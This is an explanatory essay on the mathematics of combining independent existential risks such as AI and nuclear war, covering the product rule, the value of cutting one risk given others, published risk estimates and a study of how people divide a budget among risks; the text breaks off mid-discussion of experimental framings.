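# How several catastrophic risks combine, and what reducing one of them is worth

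## What these models measure

An existential risk is a danger that could bring human history to an early end or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence that escapes human control are prominent examples. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions are also existential risks, though the chance that either ends humanity in a given century is very small. Humanity has to get through all of these dangers to have a long future, and philosophers, economists and psychologists have built mathematical models of how they combine.

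Suppose a foundation can pay for a programme that lowers the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war this century by one percentage point. One could argue that the programme is worth the same whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% or 50%, since it reduces the risk of nuclear war by the same amount, or that it is worth less at 50%, since the people it saves are more likely to die in an AI catastrophe anyway. The models calculate the programme's value in each case, and the results are sensitive to how a few terms are defined.

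### Catastrophe, survival and background risk

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. This definition follows Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), where much of the later debate starts. A war that killed 99% of people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

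Extinction is the plainest case, but Bostrom also counts as existential catastrophes futures in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in an irreparably bad form, or reaches it and then loses everything. Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) gives the examples of a nuclear war after which a small population lives at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, and a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world. Greaves also points out that defining such events by the value they destroy is awkward, because someone living just after the takeover could not be certain that it was permanent, and so could not be certain that an existential catastrophe had happened.

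Most of the models avoid this difficulty by treating every existential catastrophe as extinction. David Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) does so partly because the estimates it criticises do the same, and partly because including non-extinction catastrophes would complicate the modelling. Thorstad adds that on many views little value would remain after such a catastrophe. Arvo Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, uses "extinction risk" where earlier authors wrote "existential risk".

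Risk estimates depend heavily on how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe, above all for nuclear war. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley report two estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for the next hundred years: about a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war. Together, these estimates imply that a full-scale nuclear war would have roughly a 1 in 50 chance of ending humanity's prospects.

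Survival probability is the chance that none of the existential catastrophes under consideration happens in a given period. If the total risk this century is 20%, the survival probability for the century is 80%. We can't get this probability from a long-run frequency, because no existential catastrophe has happened yet. Bostrom therefore treats the probabilities as degrees of belief, meaning the confidence an ideally reasonable person would have given the evidence now available. Shulman and Thornley list what such a person could base these estimates on, including statistical extrapolation, trends in technology, and near-misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis.

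Background risk is all the risk that an intervention leaves untouched. If the total risk is 20% and engineered pandemics account for two percentage points of it, a biosecurity programme that removed those two points would leave a background risk of 18%. Thorstad writes this split as $r = b + n$, where $r$ is the total risk in a century, $b$ the biological part and $n$ everything else. He adds the two parts on the stated simplifying assumption that a biological and a non-biological catastrophe never strike in the same century.

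*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on economic growth and extinction under transformative AI, uses "background risk" more narrowly, always to mean the risk of extinction from causes other than AI, such as a pandemic, a nuclear war or an asteroid. Here, what counts as background depends on the programme, so for the foundation with the nuclear programme it includes AI.

### Two ways to measure a reduction, two ways to measure a risk

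An absolute reduction is measured in percentage points, so cutting a risk from 20% to 19% is an absolute reduction of one point. A relative reduction is measured as a fraction of the original risk, so a 10% relative reduction takes a 20% risk to 18%. The phrase "cuts the risk by 10%" could mean either, and a 20% risk would fall to 10% if the reduction is absolute but to 18% if it is relative.

Whether a model measures relative or absolute reductions affects what it compares. *High risk, low reward*, another paper by Thorstad, compares a cut from 20% to 10% with a cut from 2% to 1%. Both halve the risk, but the first removes ten percentage points and the second removes one. Halving the larger risk may well be harder, and one could object that the fair comparison is between a cut from 20% to 19% and a cut from 2% to 1%. Muñoz Morán uses only relative reductions because they build in diminishing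 returns, which he finds realistic. A first 10% cut lowers a 20% risk to 18%, and a second lowers it only to 16.2%. The funder's question is about an absolute reduction of one percentage point.

Risks also need a time span. Period risk is the chance of existential catastrophe in one period, usually a century, given survival until then. Cumulative risk is the chance of at least one existential catastrophe over many periods. If the period risk $r$ is the same in each of $N$ centuries, the cumulative risk is

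$$1 - (1 - r)^N.$$

The chance of getting through all $N$ centuries is $(1-r)^N$, so the cumulative risk is $1-(1-r)^N$. With a period risk of 20%, the cumulative risk is 36% over two centuries and about 89% over ten.

The same formula converts between long and short periods. Shulman and Thornley convert a 17% risk of global catastrophe over a century into a constant risk of about 1.85% per decade. By global catastrophe they mean an event that kills at least five billion people. Dividing 17% by ten would give 1.7%, which is slightly too low, because humanity faces the risk of a later decade only if it has avoided catastrophe in the earlier ones.

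### The two starting assumptions

The simplest models of combined risk assume that the risks are independent and that any one of the catastrophes ends the future.

Two risks are independent if learning how one of them turned out would not change the probability of the other. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely ways the century could go, with a 10% risk of a fatal pandemic and a 10% risk of a fatal nuclear war. The pandemic happens in ten of the hundred. If the risks are independent, nuclear war happens in one of those ten and in nine of the other ninety, a rate of one in ten in both groups. If instead both catastrophes tended to follow from a breakdown in relations between the great powers, they would happen together in more than one of the hundred, and learning that the pandemic had happened would raise the probability of the war.

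If the risks are independent, a modeller can multiply the separate survival probabilities to get the overall one. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) applies this rule to civilisations, so the fraction that survive every threat is the product of the fractions that survive each. Shulman and Thornley use it to combine three of Ord's estimates, 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. They get a total risk of 17%, whereas adding the estimates would give 18%. They explain that adding would be a mistake because each estimate is conditional on humanity not suffering an existential catastrophe from another source first. They concede that the risks might be positively correlated, but expect any plausible correlation to make little difference to the total.

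That claim concerns the total at one moment, and independence can also fail in other ways. *The Economics of p(doom)* raises the possibility that AI changes the chance of extinction from other causes, and finds it unclear in advance whether AI would increase or decrease it. If AI did change that chance, the probability of a fatal pandemic would depend on how AI development had gone.

The assumption that any one catastrophe ends the future is an assumption about value. Adam Elga, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths justify it in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (2025) on the grounds that the consequences of an existential catastrophe are so extreme that, once one has happened, it matters much less which others happen too. They contrast this with ordinary risks, whose effects add up. A household that has been burgled still has every reason to care whether it also has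 a fire. In their experiments, participants played the director of an organisation with $100 million to divide among three independent risks. The goal was to minimise the chance that any of the three disasters happened, so one disaster counted as just as bad as three.

*Total existential risk*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum (a discussion site for the effective altruism movement), defends a closely related simplification, that existential risks differ in probability but hardly at all in severity. Permanent collapse may be somewhat better or worse than extinction, but both are vastly worse than a future in which humanity fulfils its potential. The entry allows two exceptions. The first is a catastrophe that leads to a future filled with suffering, which would be far worse than an empty future. The second is a technology such as AI, which may add to existential risk while also raising what humanity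 could achieve if it survives, so counting only the risks would make the technology look worse than it is.

Muñoz Morán calls the absence of value after extinction a core assumption and says that relaxing it would completely change the approach. The assumption is hard to dispute for extinction itself, at least if one counts only the value that depends on humanity's descendants. It fits nuclear war much less well, because Ord expects humanity's potential to survive nearly all full-scale nuclear wars. A model that enters 5% for nuclear war and treats every such war as ending the future therefore assumes that nuclear war is more severe than Ord believes.

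### The standard valuation

A survival probability says how likely humanity is to have a future. To say what an improvement in that probability is worth, one also needs a value for the future itself. The standard valuation multiplies the two:

$$\text{value of an intervention} = \text{change in extinction probability} \times \text{value of the whole future}.$$

Bostrom's calculation of 2013 is the best-known example. He assumes that lives usually have positive value, that the value of two similar lives is twice that of one, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place. He then supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people throughout. That gives $10^9 \times 10^9 = 10^{18}$ years of human life, or $10^{16}$ lives of a hundred years each. Now reduce existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is $10^{-2}$,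 a millionth of it is $10^{-8}$, and

$$10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{8}.$$

By Bostrom's estimate, the reduction is worth at least a hundred million lives. He considers this conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including them raises his estimate of the future's size to $10^{52}$ lives of ordinary length. He concludes from these numbers that anyone acting out of impartial concern for humanity should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He calls this rule maxipok.

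Many people reject the ethical premises. Greaves notes that the badness of extinction depends on contested questions, such as whether it is a loss if people who might have lived never do. Shulman and Thornley base their case for government spending on the interests of people already alive, so it does not depend on Bostrom's $10^{16}$. Thorstad grants Bostrom's broad ethical framework so that any remaining disagreement is about the arithmetic.

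The calculation has two inputs, and neither depends on any risk other than the one being reduced. A nuclear programme that lowers risk by one percentage point therefore gets the same value whether AI risk is 1% or 50%. The calculation also leaves out risk in later centuries. It spreads the $10^{16}$ lives over the entire billion years, as if nothing could cut that period short once humanity had avoided the catastrophe in question. Thorstad objects that later risk shrinks the future that a reduction today can save.

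Bostrom could reply that his paper refers to reductions in *net* existential risk, and that the multiplication is correct if the change in probability already accounts for every danger in every century. Thorstad accepts this, and calls the claim misleading rather than false. He argues that the figure of $10^{8}$ lives holds only if the $10^{-8}$ is an absolute reduction in cumulative risk over the whole billion years. But no funder can observe that quantity or even sensibly estimate it directly. The foundation may have a view about how its programme changes the risk of nuclear war in the next few decades. It needed to find out how much that change affects the total risk, given AI and all the later centuries, but the standard valuation requires that answer as an input.

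### A running example

A small example is enough to follow most of the models. Over one century, humanity faces a 20% risk from AI, a 5% risk from nuclear war, and no other existential risks. The two risks are independent, and either catastrophe would end humanity's future. The separate survival probabilities are therefore 80% for AI and 95% for nuclear war. For the foundation with the nuclear programme, the AI risk is background risk. The programme cuts nuclear risk by one percentage point, from 5% to 4%, which is a relative reduction of one fifth. A one-point cut in AI risk, from 20% to 19%, would be a relative reduction of only one twentieth.

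Both figures were chosen to make the arithmetic clear and are not estimates. Ord estimates the existential risk from AI over the next century at 10%, compared with 20% in the example, and the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1%, compared with the example's nuclear risk of 5%. In 2013 Bostrom described 10–20% as fairly typical for all existential risks this century together. The funder's question can be put in terms of the example by keeping the nuclear risk at 5% and changing the AI risk from 20% to 1% or 50%.

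## Why reductions in several risks do not add up

In the running example, the AI risk is 20% and the nuclear risk is 5%. Out of 10,000 equally likely futures for the century, an AI catastrophe happens in 2,000. Because the risks are independent, nuclear war happens in 5% of those 2,000 and in 5% of the other 8,000. That makes 100 futures with both catastrophes, 1,900 with only an AI catastrophe and 400 with only a nuclear war. Humanity survives in the remaining 7,600, so its survival probability is 76%. Adding the two risks would give a survival probability of 75%, which is too low because it counts the 100 futures with both catastrophes twice.

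Write $p$ for the AI risk, $q$ for the nuclear risk and $S$ for the survival probability. Then

$$S = (1-p)(1-q),$$

and for any number $n$ of independent risks $p_1, \dots, p_n$,

$$S = (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n).$$

Each further risk multiplies the chance of survival by the chance of getting through that risk. Adding a 10% risk from pandemics to the example would lower the chance of survival from 76% to 0.9 × 76%, or 68.4%.

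### What a cut in one risk adds

The foundation's programme cuts nuclear risk from 5% to 4%, so it prevents a nuclear war in 100 of the 10,000 futures. In 20 of those 100, an AI catastrophe happens anyway. The programme saves humanity in the other 80, which raises survival by 0.8 percentage points, from 76% to 76.8%. In general, cutting nuclear risk by $b$ raises survival by $b(1-p)$, the size of the cut times the chance of surviving AI.

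For the funder, at least over one century, the programme is worth about half as much if the AI risk is 50% as it is if the AI risk is 1%, because it adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of survival instead of 0.99. It removes the same amount of nuclear risk in both cases, but the people it saves are less likely to survive afterwards when the AI risk is higher. At an AI risk of 60%, the programme adds only 0.4 points. If the AI risk were 99%, eliminating a 1% nuclear risk would raise the chance of survival only from 0.99% to 1%.

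Nuclear risk likewise reduces the benefit of cutting AI risk. If nuclear risk is 5%, a programme that cuts AI risk from 20% to 16% adds $4 \times 0.95 = 3.8$ points to the probability of survival. If nuclear risk were 30%, the same programme would add only 2.8 points.

The value of a one-point cut in a risk does not depend on the size of that risk. Taking one point off the AI risk adds 0.95 points to survival whether the AI risk starts at 20% or at 60%. A higher estimate of AI risk therefore makes nuclear work less valuable, but it does not make each point cut from the AI risk more valuable. It could still favour AI work if large risks are easier to cut. For example, a programme that removes a fifth of the AI risk takes off four points when the risk is 20% and twelve when it is 60%. But the assumption that the programme would remove the same fraction at either level needs its own evidence.

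### What two cuts add together

Now suppose that both programmes go ahead. If the AI risk falls by $a$ and the nuclear risk by $b$, the new survival probability is

$$(1-p+a)(1-q+b) = S + a(1-q) + b(1-p) + ab.$$

In the example the three gains are 3.8, 0.8 and 0.04 percentage points. Survival rises by 4.64 points, from 76% to 80.64%.

The true gain from running both programmes lies between two other totals that one might have expected. The advertised cuts, four points of AI risk and one point of nuclear risk, add up to 5, and the gains that each programme would produce on its own add up to 4.6. The two comparisons are easy to confuse, because the programmes look less valuable together when compared with the first total and more valuable when compared with the second.

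The 10,000 futures show where the differences come from. The AI programme prevents a catastrophe in 400 futures and the nuclear programme in 100, for a total of 500 prevented catastrophes. In 16 futures the nuclear programme prevents a war but an AI catastrophe happens anyway. In another 16 the AI programme prevents a catastrophe but a nuclear war happens anyway. In 4 futures the programmes prevent both catastrophes, so the total of 500 counts each of these futures twice. Subtracting 16, 16 and 4 from 500 leaves 464 futures in which the programmes save humanity.

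Those last four futures are also why the programmes do better together than their separate results suggest. Neither programme could have saved them alone, since the other catastrophe would still have happened. The AI programme alone saves humanity in 380 futures and the nuclear programme alone in 80, but together they do so in 464. The term $ab$ in the formula corresponds to these four extra futures, and because it is positive, the two reductions are complements. Each programme adds 0.04 points more when the other exists, so the nuclear programme adds 0.84 points instead of 0.8, and the AI programme adds 3.84 instead of 3.8.

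This causes a small problem in assigning credit. Suppose a different foundation pays for each programme, and each asks how much lower survival would be if it had stayed out. The nuclear funder's answer is 0.84 points and the AI funder's is 3.84. Each answer is correct for that funder's own decision, but their sum, 4.68, is more than the whole gain because both funders count the four futures that needed both programmes.

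The shortfall from the headline sum also has a simple formula:

$$(a+b) - \text{joint gain} = pq - (p-a)(q-b).$$

The right-hand side is the chance that both catastrophes happen before the cuts, minus the chance that both happen afterwards. In the example, this overlap shrinks from 1% to 0.64%, and the difference of 0.36 points is the gap between the headline sum of 5 points and the joint gain of 4.64. If the risks are independent and both are above zero, every cut removes some overlap, so the joint gain is always smaller than the headline sum, even when the programmes eliminate both risks. The headline sum would be correct only if the programmes worked solely in futures that faced exactly one catastrophe, and the remaining risks would then no longer be independent.

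The complementarity is slight in the example, where the $ab$ term makes up less than 1% of the joint gain. It becomes important when both the risks and the cuts are very large. If two risks were 90% each, the chance of survival would be 1%. Eliminating one would raise it to 10%, and then eliminating the other would raise it to 100%, a gain ten times as large as the first.

### One programme that changes both risks

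A single programme can affect several risks. An agreement between the great powers, for example, might ease military tension and also slow a race to build dangerous AI systems. Suppose, again only for illustration, that such an agreement cuts the nuclear risk by one point and the AI risk by four. Its value is the chance of survival with the agreement minus the chance without it, $0.96 \times 0.84 - 0.95 \times 0.80$, which is the same 4.64 points as before. An evaluator who scored the agreement once as a nuclear programme and once as an AI programme, and added the scores, would get 4.6 points.

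An error of that size hardly matters, but comparing survival before and after matters more when a programme lowers one risk and raises another. Suppose a programme cuts nuclear risk from 5% to 3% but raises AI risk from 20% to 21%. Adding the two changes gives a net reduction of one point, but survival rises by only 0.63 points, from 76% to $0.79 \times 0.97 = 76.63\%$. If AI risk instead rises from 60% to 61%, survival falls from 38% to 37.83%. The programme now does harm, even though it changes each risk by the same number of points, because a 60% AI risk removes more than half of the nuclear benefit and none of the damage from the extra AI risk.

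### Why logarithms of survival do add

Percentage points of survival do not add up across risks, but logarithms of survival do. Taking the logarithm of the product gives

$$\log S = \log(1-p) + \log(1-q),$$

so each risk has its own separate term. Put without logarithms, each cut multiplies survival by a factor. Cutting nuclear risk from 5% to 4% multiplies survival by $0.96/0.95$, or about 1.0105, and cutting AI risk from 20% to 16% multiplies it by $0.84/0.80 = 1.05$. Multiplying 76% by both factors gives 80.64%. The nuclear factor does not contain the AI risk. With an AI risk of 60%, the nuclear programme raises survival from 38% to 38.4%, which is the same proportional increase as from 76% to 76.8%.

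A post on the EA Forum, *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice*, applies this to someone deciding which risk to work on. If a career reduces a risk from $p$ to $p - d$, it multiplies the overall probability of survival by $1 + d/(1-p)$, so the best career has the highest $d/(1-p)$. The post's example has risks of 90% from AI, 10% from biological causes and 1% from asteroids. These can add up to more than 100% because independent catastrophes can coincide. For AI, $d$ is divided by 0.1, and for biological risk by 0.9. A person would have to remove nine times as many percentage points of biological risk as of AI risk to do the same amount of good.

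When survival is unlikely, a small increase in the chance of surviving one catastrophe can be worth more than a much larger increase for another. Elga and colleagues consider two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving, so the chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% multiplies that chance by 2.25, to 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% only doubles it, to 3.2%.

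Some comparisons between programmes do not depend on other risks, because those risks shrink the value of both programmes in the same proportion. A funder choosing between a nuclear programme and a pandemic programme, for example, can ignore AI risk. But AI risk matters to a funder choosing between the nuclear programme and bed nets against malaria. The value of the nets depends much less on whether humanity survives the century, so a high AI risk counts mainly against the nuclear programme. Two people who disagree about AI risk could therefore agree on the best way to spend money on the other existential risks but disagree about whether to spend it on those risks at all.

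Log survival is convenient for calculation, but it is not a measure of value. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% adds as much to the logarithm as raising it from 50% to 100%, but on the standard valuation the second improvement is worth fifty times as much.

The career post also covers uncertainty about the size of the risks. If the uncertainties about different risks are independent, one can put the average of each risk into the product. Suppose the funder thinks the AI risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. The average is 25.5%, and the nuclear programme adds 0.745 percentage points to the probability of survival. One reader doubted the independence assumption, because many uncertainties affect several risks at once, such as whether civilisation could recover from a collapse. The author granted that independence might sometimes fail but expected it to hold often, since doubts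 about AI probably have little to do with doubts about pandemics. If the uncertainties are correlated, or if one catastrophe makes another more likely, the simple product gives the wrong survival probability.

### When the discount is small

Within one period, the value of reducing a risk falls only in proportion to the chance of dying from something else. If all the other risks together come to 5%, the reduction keeps 95% of the value it would have if there were no other risks. Whether the product rule matters in practice therefore depends on how large the risks are. Over many centuries the loss of value can be far larger, because the people who survive this century still have to survive the later ones.

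Ord works through the mathematics of combined risks in *The Precipice* (2020). According to Elga, Ord notes in Appendix D that the interaction between risks makes very little difference when all of them are close to zero. *A critique of The Precipice*, which four people wrote for a contest in criticizing influential texts, criticizes much of Ord's chapter on comparing risks but describes this part of it as very solid.

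The critique then takes a shortcut of its own, using the ratio of two probabilities to approximate the relative value of removing two risks. With an AI risk of one in six and an asteroid risk of one in 100,000, the ratio is about 17,000 to 1. By the product rule, removing the AI risk adds almost exactly one sixth to the probability of survival. Removing the asteroid risk adds only five sixths of 1/100,000, because AI ends humanity's future in the remaining sixth of cases. The true ratio is therefore about 20,000 to 1, and the shortcut understates it by a sixth, which is too little to affect the comparison when one risk is so much larger than the other.

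When Elga presented his experiment on the EA Forum, he and a commenter, Vasco Grilo, discussed how much the effect matters for realistic risks. Grilo pointed out that one of the examples had risks of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leave a survival probability below 0.1%. He thinks humanity's chance of surviving the near term is close to 100%. If so, one can add up the reductions in the separate risks and fund whichever programme removes the most risk per dollar. Elga agreed that the interaction makes little difference when all risks are very close to zero. Grilo replied that it is enough if no risk is above 10%. He derived the same formula as above, with the $ab$ term, and argued that the term is negligible for modest sums of money.

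Elga answered with a calculation for two risks. Let $s_1$ be the chance of surviving one of them and $s_2$ the chance of surviving the other. Adding a small amount $x$ to $s_1$ raises overall survival by $x s_2$, and adding it to $s_2$ raises overall survival by $x s_1$. The first gain is $s_2/s_1$ times the second. If the survival chances are 90% and 99%, the gain from reducing the more dangerous risk is 10% larger. If they are 80% and 99%, it is about 24% larger. Elga concluded that the difference is modest for risks that humanity has more than a 90% chance of surviving.

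Grilo's threshold seems about right for choosing between programmes. If neither risk is above 10%, removing a percentage point from one is worth at most 11% more than removing a point from the other, since $1/0.9$ is about 1.11. Ranking programmes by headline reductions could then mislead a funder only when the programmes are within 11% of each other in cost-effectiveness, and nobody can estimate the cost-effectiveness of preventing nuclear war that precisely. This argument depends on the 10% limit, so the remaining disagreement is about how dangerous AI is. For someone who puts the risk from AI at 50% and the risk from nuclear war at 1%, removing a point of AI risk is worth almost twice as much as removing a point of nuclear risk.

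### What published estimates imply

Ord's estimates of 10% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war are still useful here because both concern existential catastrophe and come from the same person. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* reports his warning that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. The table applies the product rule to his estimates and to estimates three times as large and a third as large.

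| Estimates | AI risk | Nuclear risk | Share of a nuclear cut that raises survival | Share of an AI cut that raises survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example (illustrative) | 20% | 5% | 80% | 95% |
| Ord, divided by three | 3.3% | 0.03% | 96.7% | 99.97% |
| Ord | 10% | 0.1% | 90% | 99.9% |
| Ord, multiplied by three | 30% | 0.3% | 70% | 99.7% |

On Ord's figures, AI risk reduces the value of nuclear work by 10%, while nuclear risk reduces the value of AI work by only 0.1%. In *The Precipice revisited*, a lecture given four years after the book, Ord (2024) judged that the risk of nuclear war had increased because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race. But even if the existential risk from nuclear war were ten times his original estimate, it would reduce the value of AI work by only 1%.

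The AI figure is harder to establish. The post on Ord's estimates describes even a claim of accuracy to within a factor of three as surprisingly confident for a question like this. It also notes that Ord does not define exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. His 10% might leave out people who deliberately misuse AI, or AI systems that destabilise nuclear deterrence. If so, the total risk from AI would be higher than 10%, and the discount on nuclear work would be larger too.

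Surveys of forecasters give limits on the discount. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists in the various risks and for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The risk from all causes but one can't be larger than the total, so every reduction in extinction risk keeps at least 94% of its headline value on the experts' figure, and at least 99% on the superforecasters'. There is no clear reason yet to prefer one group's figure. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute found that the two groups had been about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, though accuracy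 over three years may be weak evidence about forecasts for 2100.

The institute's newer survey, from May and June 2026, asked about a milder outcome, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and at 10% if it is rapid. Most such catastrophes might leave survivors, and the review article *Extinction of the human species* notes that only some global catastrophes would lead to extinction. But any catastrophe that killed everyone within five years would also count, so the survey figures are rough upper limits on the chance of sudden extinction from AI. On this basis, nuclear work would keep at least 90% of its value if AI progress is rapid. The limits do not cover a future in which AI systems permanently take control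 but leave most people alive, which would also be an existential catastrophe. Someone who considers such a takeover likely should discount nuclear work by more than the survey figures imply.

For the rapid scenario, the same experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15%. If the chance of one caused by AI is 10% and the causes are independent, the product rule implies a chance of $1 - 0.85/0.90$, or about 5.6%, for everything else. Reducing AI risk would then keep at least 94% of the value it would have if there were no other risks. This calculation is rough because the 10% and 15% are medians that may not come from the same people. Some of the forecasters would also object to separating AI from other causes, because they argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it.

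The most detailed recent forecasts for nuclear war concern an even milder event. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely a nuclear catastrophe was by 2045, meaning a use of nuclear weapons that kills at least ten million people. The experts put the chance at 5% and the superforecasters at about 1%. Since any nuclear war that caused extinction would also be a catastrophe by this definition, the risk of nuclear extinction by 2045 should reduce the value of AI work by at most 5%, and probably far less.

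According to a summary of *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the experts in this survey thought that nuclear-armed states could reduce the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 20% if they regularly reviewed their safeguards against accidental launches. The superforecasters expected a 10% reduction. On the experts' figures, the reviews would cut the risk from 5% to 4%, the same one-point reduction as in the running example.

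But this is a one-point cut in the risk of ten million deaths, and few of those catastrophes would end humanity's future. If Ord's implied ratio of 1 in 50 for full-scale nuclear wars held here, the reviews would cut existential risk by 0.02 points. The true cut is probably smaller, since a war that kills ten million people can be much smaller than a full-scale one. A 10% AI risk would lower the gain in survival by only another tenth, from 0.02 to 0.018 points. A funder who wants to know how much nuclear work improves humanity's chance of surviving this century would therefore learn much more from research on how people would fare after a nuclear war than from a better estimate of AI risk, unless the AI risk is far above 10%.

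## Dividing a budget among several risks

A foundation with money for several risks has to decide how much to spend on each. Elga and colleagues worked out the best division for a simple case and then tested how close people come to it. In their model, a funder has a budget $T$ and faces $n$ independent risks. Before the funder spends anything, humanity has a chance $s_i$ of surviving risk $i$, and each unit of money adds $a_i$ to that chance. If the funder spends $v_i$ on each risk, the chance of surviving all of them is

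$$S = (s_1+a_1v_1)(s_2+a_2v_2)\cdots(s_n+a_nv_n).$$

The funder chooses nonnegative amounts $v_i$ that add up to $T$ and make $S$ as large as possible. The model assumes that the budget is too small to eliminate any of the risks and that returns are linear, so the last dollar spent on a risk reduces it by as many percentage points as the first.

### Where the next dollar should go

Suppose the funder has already spent $v_i$ on a risk and adds a small amount $x$. The chance of surviving that risk grows by the factor

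$$\frac{s_i+a_i(v_i+x)}{s_i+a_iv_i} = 1+\frac{x}{s_i/a_i+v_i}.$$

Overall survival is the product of the chances of surviving each risk, so it grows by the same factor. The next dollar therefore does the most good where $s_i/a_i+v_i$ is smallest, and the first dollar should go to the risk with the lowest ratio $s_i/a_i$. This ratio is the amount of money that would double the chance of surviving the risk if returns stayed linear up to that amount. It is low when survival is unlikely or when money is effective. Elga and colleagues call it the "complacency" of a risk, because a funder can be more relaxed about a risk with a higher ratio.

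In their example, the survival chances are 4% and 40%, and the budget can raise the first to 9% or the second to 80%. If the whole budget counts as one unit of money, the ratios of initial survival chance to increase are $0.04/0.05 = 0.8$ and $0.40/0.40 = 1$, so a funder who has to choose one risk should choose the first, which has the lower ratio.

A funder who can split the money does better still. Each unit spent on a risk raises $s_i/a_i+v_i$ by one, and each further percentage point is then a smaller proportion of the chance of surviving that risk. The two sums are equal once the first risk has received a fifth of the budget, and the rest should be split equally. The first risk therefore gets 60% of the budget and the second gets 40%. Overall survival rises from 1.6% to 3.92%, compared with 3.6% if all the money goes to the first risk.

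The same reasoning gives the full rule. Number the risks from the lowest ratio to the highest, write $c_i$ for $s_i/a_i$, and let $\bar c_k$ be the average ratio of the first $k$ risks. If $k$ risks receive money, they must all end at the same level of $c_i+v_i$, which is $T/k+\bar c_k$. The spending on each of them is therefore

$$v_i = \frac{T}{k} + (\bar c_k - c_i),$$

and the other risks get nothing. The right $k$ is the largest number for which the formula still gives risk $k$ a positive amount. Each funded risk gets an equal share, plus or minus the distance between its own ratio and the average. A third risk with a ratio of 2 would get nothing in the example, because the first two only reach a level of 1.4. It would start to receive money if the budget were more than 2.2 times as large.

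In the running example, suppose for illustration that the budget is 1 and that spending all of it on either risk adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving that risk, so $a = 0.02$ for both. The ratios are then $0.80/0.02 = 40$ for AI and $0.95/0.02 = 47.5$ for nuclear war. Spending the whole budget on AI raises its ratio only to 41, which is still below 47.5, so AI work should get everything. The two starting ratios would be equal if $a$ for nuclear war were $0.02 \times 0.95/0.80 = 0.02375$, about 19% higher than for AI, and the budget should then be split evenly. If $a$ for nuclear war were 0.024, its starting ratio would be 39.58, and nuclear work should get about 71% of the budget.

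| Division of the budget | Survival if nuclear work responds at 0.02 | Survival if nuclear work responds at 0.024 |
|---|---|---|
| All to AI | 77.900% | 77.900% |
| Half to each | 77.760% | 77.922% |
| 29% to AI, 71% to nuclear | 77.696% | 77.924% |
| All to nuclear | 77.600% | 77.920% |

The best division depends heavily on the response of nuclear risk to spending. Nuclear work should get nothing if this response is below about 0.0232 and everything if it is above about 0.0244, and nobody can estimate it that precisely. But a wrong division does little harm when the two options are nearly tied. At a response of 0.024, spending everything on AI lowers the chance of survival by only 0.024 percentage points compared with the best division.

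The range in which both risks should get money is narrow because the budget is small compared with the problem. Doubling the chance of surviving AI would take 40 such budgets, whereas in Elga and colleagues' example one budget more than doubles a survival chance of 4%. If returns were linear, a funder with a realistic budget should therefore nearly always spend it all on a single risk.

### How people divide the money

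Elga and colleagues tested whether members of the American public follow this rule in their experiment with a hypothetical $100 million. They generated 120 tasks, each with three risks that had randomly generated survival chances and responses to money, and chose them so that the best allocations ranged from an even split to nearly everything on one risk. Each participant did six tasks. Across three versions of the experiment, the researchers recruited 3,603 people, of whom 2,072 finished and passed the checks.

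In the first version, participants spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is zero if one risk gets everything and about 1.10 if each gets a third. The best allocations had an average entropy of 0.83, about the same as a 68/22/10 split, while the participants' allocations averaged 1.03, about the same as a 50/30/20 split. Some of the gap may be an artefact if the researchers calculated entropy from the average allocation in each task, since people who each put all their money on a different risk would average out to an even split.

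Participants also responded too weakly to baseline survival. Elga and colleagues fitted a formula that gives a risk more money the less likely survival is and the more effective spending is, with a separate weight for each factor. The weights that best matched the participants' allocations were 0.97 for survival and 2.39 for effectiveness, while those that best matched the optimal allocations were 3.63 and 2.98. Participants thus gave effectiveness about 80% of its optimal weight and survival only about a quarter. They also were not simply adding up percentage points, because someone who did that would spend the whole budget wherever it bought the most points, and this strategy fitted the data badly.

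One possible explanation is that the ratio is hard to work out from risks and risk reductions, so the researchers tested two other framings on new participants. The first described each project by how much it raised the chance of avoiding the disaster, and gave what that chance would be if the project received the full budget. The second also gave the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance. This factor ranks the risks in the same order as the ratio.

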